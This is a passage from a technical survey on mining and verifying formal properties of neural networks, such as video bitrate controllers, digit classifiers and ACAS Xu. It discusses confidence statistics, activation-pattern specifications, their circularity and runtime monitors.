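Some refutations do expose a bad decision. In one attack on the big network, the buffer held only one piece of video and the previous download had been slow, but the network chose 4,300 kbps, while the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 300 kbps. A piece at the higher rate is about 14 times as large, so playback would probably stall.

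In another, less convincing attack, the network chose the lowest bitrate when the buffer was fairly full and only the last download had been slow. The buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 1,850 kbps, but its choice depends on the buffer and would have been the same even if the connection had just collapsed. The network's choice may have been needlessly low, or it may have been based on information that the older algorithm doesn't use.

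The main difficulty with using old algorithms as a standard is that engineers replace them with neural networks to get better decisions, and a better decision can break a property mined from the old algorithm. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this and describe their properties as guidance rather than strict requirements.

A counterexample can also be an input that cannot occur. The properties restrict only four of Pensieve's inputs, and the verifier could set each of the others to any value in its observed range. Flinkow and colleagues describe such default bounds, inferred from data, as standard in network verification. But the inputs depend on one another. A 6-second download at 10 megabits per second delivers 60 megabits, while a 4-second piece of video at the highest bitrate contains only about 17. If the observed speeds go that high, the verifier can combine a download time and a connection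 speed that no real player would encounter together.

To find out which explanation applies, an engineer can check whether the counterexample is physically possible and then simulate the outcome of each choice. If the network's choice leads to a stall and the old algorithm's doesn't, the network is at fault. If the network's choice gives a better picture without a stall, the engineer should drop the property. A risky choice may turn out well by luck in a short simulation, so the simulation should cover a range of future network conditions.

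Passing is ambiguous too, because the old algorithms can share a flaw. If both react too late when a phone enters a tunnel, the mined properties will allow the late reaction. Adding more algorithms would help only partly, because Chaudhary and colleagues expect that to leave fewer usable cells. SpecTRA can forbid an output only if it is absent from every log. SpecTRA also drops cells with too few steps, which removes rare emergencies.

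### Why confidence cannot replace review

A single legitimate exception makes a property wrong. When a trusted algorithm violates a mined property, either the algorithm made a mistake or the property forbids an acceptable output, and someone has to inspect the exceptions to find out which. A property with 87% confidence has 13 exceptions for every 100 steps it covers, and enforcing it without inspecting them could make a network worse.

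Even a property with 100% confidence may have exceptions that the data doesn't show. If the property covers 120 independent steps and none is an exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 2.5%, by the earlier calculation for counts of zero.

*Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) also points out that there is no fixed threshold above which confidence is good. One remedy is to divide confidence by how often the postcondition holds in the whole log, which gives a ratio called lift. Suppose the trusted controller coasts in 95% of all steps. If the property "if d ≥ 50, coast" has 95% confidence, its lift is 1, so knowing that d ≥ 50 doesn't help predict whether the controller coasts. The braking property also has 95% confidence, but the controller brakes in only 5% of all steps, so its lift is 19. This matters for SpecTRA because nine of its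 30 video properties forbid just one bitrate. If an algorithm rarely chooses that bitrate, almost any box will give high confidence.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. If a miner tests 10,000 patterns that have no real basis and each has a 1% chance of passing, about 100 will pass. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) explains that thresholds on support and confidence can't solve this alone, because low thresholds let false rules through and high ones discard real rules. It instead uses statistical tests that correct for the number of rules tried.

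Another control is a shuffle test like the one in *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*. For the video logs, one could randomly reassign the recorded bitrates to the recorded inputs and run the miner again. Any properties it finds in the shuffled log are coincidences, and their number indicates how many of the original 30 might be coincidences too. The test can't detect a tendency that the old algorithms share, because that is a real pattern in the data.

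The whole set of properties also needs a score. In *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023), every rule mined from a log could reach the chosen confidence threshold while the complete set fell below it. For example, if 30 properties apply to the same inputs and each fails on a different 1% of them, the set holds on only 70%. SpecTRA's published confidence avoids this problem because it requires all applicable properties to hold.

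### Mining from labelled data

Where no trusted algorithm exists, recorded outcomes can take its place. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on labelled examples. The tree splits the inputs using tests such as x₁ ≤ 0.5, so each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. For a classifier, the most common label in the box becomes the required output. For a numerical output, the allowed range is the mean of the values in the box plus or minus one standard deviation. If those values are normally distributed, this range excludes about 32% of the examples used to build the property.

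One network predicts a wireless base station's data rate from the rate's last four values. Jin and colleagues used 791,904 test examples to compare the mined properties for this task with properties people wrote, such as "if the rate has risen steadily, it will rise again".

| | Support | Confidence | Covered examples with a wrong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41% | 89.62% | 34,121 |
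| Mined by AutoSpec | almost 100% | 71.89% | 222,587 |

Jin and colleagues combine accuracy and coverage into an F1 score. The mined set scores higher, 83.63% to 54.22%. F1 is reasonable for comparing predictors, but in verification a wrong requirement is worse than a missing one. A network that predicted every test value perfectly would violate the mined set on more than a quarter of the examples. On this task, a plain grid that Jin and colleagues included as a baseline had a higher F1 score and higher confidence than AutoSpec.

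AutoSpec also certifies a minimum accuracy for each property, but the certificate is nearly worthless for small boxes. Its definition of accuracy counts every example outside the box as a success, although the property holds there only vacuously, because it doesn't apply. If a box contains 45 of 45,000 examples and the property is wrong on all 45, its accuracy is still 99.9%. This explains how, on a task with 4,096 inputs, all the mined properties passed the certification test although their confidence was only 43.22%.

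The certificate would be informative if it used only the covered examples. For n = 45 and 95% certainty, the bound that Jin and colleagues use, √(ln(1/δ)/2n), gives a margin of 18 percentage points, which would show how little 45 examples can establish. The examples would also have to be new, because the bound assumes that someone chose the property before seeing them, but AutoSpec applies the bound to the same data from which it mined the property.

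### Language models as filters and translators

In *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) mine logical rules that hold throughout a set of network measurements. They prefer the strongest rules that still fit, which removes thousands of weaker restatements. A language model with access to networking documents then discards rules that fit the data but are meaningless. The remaining rules constrain a generative model's output, but the same filter could screen candidate properties for a verifier.

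To test the filter, the researchers swapped the conclusions of known rules and kept the results that still fitted the data. One such rule was that a packet with source port 80 does not have source port 433. The filter had a precision of over 98% and a false positive rate of under 0.73%. If a false positive is a meaningless rule that passes the filter, fewer than 73 of every 10,000 meaningless rules would pass. Rules made by swapping may also be easier to recognise as meaningless than natural coincidences, such as a ban on two middle bitrates. The filter also does not test whether a meaningful rule is correct.

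Language models can also translate a person's requirement into a verifier's input. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts sentences such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object and the action, an object detector finds the beak in a photograph, and a script writes a robustness property for the pixels in that area. A verifier then checks the property as usual.

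The researchers judged the drafts by hand. The two language models they tried, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of cases and the action in 95% to 100%. The detector was much less reliable at finding the object in the photograph, succeeding in 55% of cases with its best setting and 23% with its worst. At least one setting succeeded in 83% of cases, but someone would have to pick the right setting each time to reach that rate.

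If the detector marks a patch of sky instead of the beak, the verifier may prove that covering the sky doesn't change the answer, which has nothing to do with the beak. The system therefore asks the user to approve the marked area before verification starts. This should be much easier than reviewing a formula, because most people can tell whether a rectangle covers a beak.

However, the approval step shows the user the location but not the action. One example in the model's instructions translates "even if the cars are not clear" as adding noise, although the user might have meant blur or low contrast. Meaning can also change slightly with tables of numbers. The paper illustrates a requirement about loan applicants "younger than 50" with the constraint that age is at most 50, which includes 50-year-olds. Showing the user a 50-year-old applicant and asking whether the requirement applies would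 expose the difference.

In this system, a person still supplies the requirement. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a language model proposes requirements for a neural network from scratch and domain experts judge them. Research on ordinary programs has gone further, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that most of it evaluates specifications by checking whether a given program satisfies them. A specification that every program satisfies would pass this check, while a correct specification can fail it if the program has a bug.

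*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It gives language models both a written requirement and code that may be wrong, then sorts the resulting specifications into correct, wrong, weak and misled. The same test would suit neural networks. Researchers could give a language model the requirement for the braking car and logs from a network that brakes too late, and count how often the drafted property permits the late braking.

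## Mining properties from the network's own activations

Miners that learn from data or trusted algorithms usually describe inputs directly, for instance as boxes. Boxes work poorly for images, because small ones contain no new images and large ones contain images of the wrong class. A miner can instead describe inputs by the activations they produce in the network. Two pictures of a 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still turn mostly the same neurons on and off.

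### On and off neurons as a precondition

A neural activation pattern consists of a list A of neurons that must be on and a list D of neurons that must be off. All other neurons are free. An input follows the pattern if it turns on every neuron in A and no neuron in D. With one pattern for each class ℓ, the property to verify is

for all x, if x follows the pattern for ℓ, then class(N(x)) = ℓ.

To mine these patterns, Geng and colleagues run the network on every training image labelled ℓ and record the share s of images that turn each neuron on. They then choose a threshold δ above 0.5 and set

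A = neurons with s ≥ δ, and D = neurons with s ≤ 1 − δ.

One of their illustrations is a network with six neurons that separates ten green points from ten red ones. With δ = 1, the neuron states they list give these patterns:

| Neuron | Green points that turn it on | Red points that turn it on | Green pattern | Red pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | on | free |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | free | on |
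| 3 | 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | on | off |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | off | on |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | on | free |

(The paper prints the red pattern with neurons 4 and 5 the other way round, which contradicts its own list of states.)

Lowering δ makes a pattern stricter, because more neurons qualify. At δ = 0.8, the red pattern also requires neuron 1 to be on and neuron 6 to be off. Two red points have neuron 1 off and a third has neuron 6 on, so only seven of the ten still follow the whole pattern, even though each neuron meets the 80% threshold on its own.

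### Coverage and precision on handwritten digits

The same trade-off appears on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The last two columns add up the counts for all ten digits.

| δ | Zeros that follow the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that follow it | Ones that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it | All patterns: right digit | All patterns: wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
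| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering δ from 1.00 to 0.99 excludes a fifth of the zeros, but also 19 of the 20 images of other digits that had matched. At δ = 0.90, the patterns cover only 8% of the test images.

The zero for digit 1 at δ = 0.99 is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's examples, a test image labelled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1. The two results may come from different networks.

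### What the verifier proved

For digit 1 at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern as a 1. The proof has no ε limit, so it covers the whole input space. The 959 test images that follow the pattern are witnesses for the property. Its support is 84% among test images of a 1, compared with 0% for balls around training images.

The 84% applies to one digit, although the paper's abstract gives it as a result for MNIST. The ten patterns together cover 78% of the test images at this δ, and at least one pattern does not guarantee its class.

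That failure appeared when Geng and colleagues combined patterns with ε-balls, requiring an input to follow the pattern and lie within ε of a given image. They took seven images from the 2021 verification competition around which a network was known not to be robust. With the δ = 0.99 pattern added, Marabou proved robustness for all seven at ε = 0.05 and for six at ε = 0.3. For the remaining image, a 9, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but is classified as 4. This input is also a counterexample to the property without an ε limit.

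Adding a pattern to the precondition does not make the network more robust. The network still misclassifies the altered images that violated the original properties, but the new precondition excludes them. Users benefit only if another part of the system checks the neurons for the pattern while the network is running.

For CIFAR-10 photographs, no pattern exists at δ = 1.00. With δ = 0.90 and ε = 0.12, Marabou proved three of seven cases, each ruling out only one wrong class. If δ = 0.90 is as strict on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, these patterns cover few photographs.

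### Inputs that follow two patterns

The test for contradictory properties can also check that no input follows the patterns of two classes. If one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, as with neurons 4 and 5 in the six-neuron example, no input can follow both. Otherwise, a verifier has to search for an input that follows both.

Geng and colleagues could construct such an input for all 45 pairs of digits at δ = 1.00, but proved that none exists for any pair at δ = 0.99.

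When both properties hold without an ε limit, this check adds nothing, because an input that followed both patterns would need to have two classes at once. The check is informative when a property hasn't been proved, but it can't replace the proof. For the input that follows the pattern for 9 but is classified as 4, the check guarantees only that the input doesn't also follow the pattern for 4.

### Removing neurons that the proof does not need

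A mined pattern includes every neuron on which enough examples agree, whether or not the proof needs it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues remove the neurons it doesn't need, much as one would test a property for unnecessary clauses. They drop the required state of one neuron and run the verifier again. If the proof still holds, they leave that neuron unconstrained; otherwise, they restore its required state. They then repeat the test on the next neuron.

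One pass is enough because freeing a neuron never shrinks the region. If freeing a neuron breaks the proof early, it would also break the proof later, when more of the others are free. The result is minimal, meaning that freeing any remaining neuron breaks the proof, but a different order might leave fewer neurons. The researchers also kept a neuron whenever the verifier took more than five minutes, so some unnecessary neurons may remain.

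The table shows results for a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons and a tumour classifier with 128.

| Class | Neurons in the mined pattern | Neurons left | Test support before | Test support after | Estimated growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% | 10⁸ times |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% | 10⁶ times |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% | 10⁹ times |
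| Tumour class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.4% | 95.4% | 10⁵ times |
| Tumour class 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.3% | 94.4% | 10⁵ times |

The main result is the gain in support. For digit 1, the minimal pattern guarantees the class and covers almost as many test images as the δ = 1.00 pattern, which covers 99% but does not guarantee the class. Choosing neurons by their effect on the proof therefore works much better than applying one threshold to all of them.

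Volume is again a poor guide, because a 10⁸-fold increase spread over 784 pixels widens each pixel's range by only about 2.4%. The volume estimate is also crude, because it starts from one training image, changes one pixel at a time until the pattern no longer holds, and multiplies the resulting widths. The box this produces can include images outside the region, and Geng and colleagues warn of a large bias if the starting image is near a corner.

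The published starting support for digit 1 is 70%, but the earlier paper reported 84%, apparently for the same network and δ. The appendix repeats the figures for digits 0, 1 and 4 under six other digits, so only the figures for those three digits are reliable. The 2024 version also accepts patterns that hold only within ε-balls, so some of the proofs may apply only within those balls.

Verified boxes covered only 4.23% of the "weak left" area of ACAS Xu. In the 2024 version, Geng and colleagues report that a pattern mined from the whole area covered 26.36% and that removing neurons raised this to 32.43%. In the 2025 version, they report an increase from 21.37% to 54.43%, which still leaves almost half of the area unverified.

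The full method needs one verifier call per neuron, or 751 for digit 0. Freeing random groups of neurons took 33 calls and left 532 neurons in the pattern, with 93% support. A third method generates adversarial images and keeps the neurons whose states in those images differ from the pattern. It needs few or no verifier calls, so the researchers could apply it to VGG-19, a large image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. No verifier can check patterns of that size, so those results are unproved. The estimated patterns covered 23% to 41% of the test images in five classes.

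### Input properties and layer properties

In 2019, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* introduced two ways to mine patterns. One is the input property, which fixes some neurons and every neuron that feeds into them. Each fixed neuron adds one linear inequality on the input, so the inputs that satisfy the property form a single polytope.

In the paper's example, the first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Requiring the first neuron to be on and the second to be off means

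x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

The later layers then always output class 1. If the second neuron is unconstrained, the input (4, 3) also qualifies, but the network puts it in class 2, so the proof needs both neurons.

A layer property fixes the states of neurons in only one hidden layer. Its region is a union of polytopes and can contain inputs that look quite different. To find layer properties, the researchers recorded the states of a layer's neurons on many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, and a verifier checks the patterns that have no exceptions in the data.

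On one ACAS Xu network, a layer pattern for "clear of conflict" covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. The verifier proved the pattern only after two rounds of tightening, so the proved version may cover fewer inputs. The researchers also proved 3,600 input properties, which together covered 5,532 recorded inputs, an average of fewer than two each. A property that fixes so many neurons has little more support than a small ε-ball.

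*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into a tool that also accepts numerical limits on neurons, such as "at least 0.2". If the verifier cannot prove a rule, the tool narrows the region and tries again. Its last attempt covers a single recorded input and always succeeds, so "proved" means little unless the report also gives the region the proof covers.

### The circularity objection

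The main objection to these properties is that they are circular:

1. The precondition describes the states of the network's own neurons.
2. The network computes its answer from those neurons, so its weights alone determine whether the pattern leads to class ℓ.
3. A proof therefore relates one stage of the network's computation to a later stage.
4. Whether the answer is right depends on something outside the network, such as what people see in the picture.
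5. The proof therefore cannot show that the answer is right.

In the braking network, for example, a miner could discover the rule "if the neuron's output exceeds the coast score of 0.2, the car brakes". This rule is provable and covers every input on which the car brakes, but it describes the same behaviour that makes the car hit the vehicle ahead. If someone raised the coast score to 0.35, the miner would find a limit of 0.35, and the verifier would prove that rule too.

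A published example is almost as empty. Gopinath and colleagues report a 15-second proof of a rule for the digit 5. The rule applies to a layer with ten neurons, which appear to be the ten digits' scores. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight other digits to be below 1,779. These bounds already guarantee that 5 outscores those eight, so only the comparison with 9 required a proof. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* had warned that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting.

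Defenders can reply that the miner uses labelled data to choose which patterns to keep. The pattern for 7 comes from images that people labelled 7. If the network mistook every 7 for a 1, that pattern would lead to class 1 and the proof for 7 would fail. If the network gave the same answer for every image, the proofs would fail for nine of the ten digits. So the ten properties together are not trivially satisfied, and proving them all would rule out gross errors.

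But an ordinary accuracy test would reveal those errors too, and mining can hide smaller ones. Suppose 50 of 6,000 training sevens have a crossbar that makes the network read them as ones. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for 7 still includes every neuron on which all the other sevens agree, because these 50 images are under 1% of the class. The pattern can therefore still be provable, but it doesn't cover the 50 images. Some of them may follow the pattern for 1, in which case the network provably gives them the wrong class.

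Gopinath and colleagues can use labels to mine rules for images that the network classifies correctly, but labels exist only for recorded images, so the verifier checks only the predicted class.

The better evidence that patterns pick out right answers is a count of test images. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 MNIST test images follow one of the ten patterns, and only 24 of them (0.3%) have a label different from the pattern's. Geng and colleagues show images of this kind that they believe people mislabelled. The count is good evidence about similar images, but it doesn't depend on a proof.

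The proof also shows that the network never assigns another class to an image that follows the pattern for 1, however unusual the image is. It does not show whether all those images look like a 1. Geng and colleagues call the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit. To test whether it is one, researchers could search for images that follow the pattern but look as little like a 1 as possible, and ask people what they see.

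The objection is therefore correct about what the proof establishes, but it does not apply when the pattern is only an intermediate step. To prove a human-written property "A implies B", one can prove that A implies a layer pattern and that the pattern implies B. For one ACAS Xu property, this reduced verification time from 31 minutes to 7. The proved property is about distances, angles and speeds, so it doesn't matter that the pattern came from the network.

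### Checking patterns while the network runs

Another reply to the objection is to check patterns during operation and treat an answer as doubtful if the input doesn't follow the pattern for the predicted class. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) tested a version of this without proofs in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. They stored the pattern of neuron states for every correctly classified training image and flagged a new image if its pattern differed from every stored pattern for its predicted class in more than γ neurons.

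The digit classifier made 119 errors per 10,000 images. With γ = 0, the stricter setting, the monitor flagged 766 images, including 82 of the errors. With γ = 2, it flagged 60, including 19 errors. Flagged images were much more likely than average to be misclassified, but the monitor still missed almost a third of the errors with γ = 0 and most of them with γ = 2.

Monitors may be better at noticing unfamiliar conditions. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a laboratory test of a monitor on a network that plans a vehicle's path from images. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images and warned substantially more often in the dark, at a construction site and on ice. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that counts how many neurons are outside their usual limits, so that a single neuron doesn't trigger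 an alarm.

Mined rules can also fail completely on new data. Gopinath and colleagues mined rules from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. Their main rule for correct answers had no exceptions in training. On test images, it matched 69 of 100 correct answers, but the published precision implies that it also matched 34 of 49 wrong ones. That is 69% of each group, so the rule was no better than chance. The rules could use any of 263,168 activation values but were mined from only about 350 training images, which makes coincidences likely.

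Proving a pattern adds little to such a monitor, because the system already has the network's answer. The proof also doesn't stop an attacker who alters an image of a 1 so that the network classifies it as an 8. If the altered image follows the pattern for 8, it passes the check, and the proof confirms only that the network outputs 8.

An experiment on VGG-19 leaves open whether a monitor could use these patterns to detect adversarial images. Geng and colleagues made 100 adversarial versions of each selected image, and none matched the pattern they were checked against. That pattern appears to have been the one for the image's original class. If so, the result was guaranteed, because the network assigns the original class to any image that matches a valid pattern for it, and these images were misclassified. A monitor needs the altered images to violate the pattern for their new class, preferably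 even when the attacker knows that pattern and tries to match it.

### Inspection and retraining

A person can hardly judge a list of 480 neuron states. Geng and colleagues leave translating the patterns into readable form for future work.

Translation is feasible when a network has few inputs. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* derived the property that experts confirmed as valid and new from an ACAS Xu layer pattern. The property requires "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 48,608 feet directly behind and flying in nearly the opposite direction, at any combination of speeds. An expert can see why this is right, because the aircraft are moving apart. For digits, the researchers drew sample images from inside the regions. These samples can reveal an obvious mistake but show only a tiny part of the region.

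Retraining voids a pattern because neuron 137 may respond to something else afterwards. Even a change that leaves every answer the same can void it. Swapping neurons 4 and 5 in the six-neuron network, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, but the old green pattern then requires the wrong neuron to be on, and none of the ten green points follows it. A property about distance and speed keeps its meaning when the network changes, so the verifier only has to check it again. Chaudhary and colleagues give this as an advantage of the properties they mine from trusted algorithms, which also apply to other networks and which people can check using domain knowledge.

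A team can mine new patterns after each retraining, but these will describe the new network, including any errors it has learned. If the car brakes later after retraining, the new pattern will describe the later braking, and the verifier may prove that pattern just as easily.
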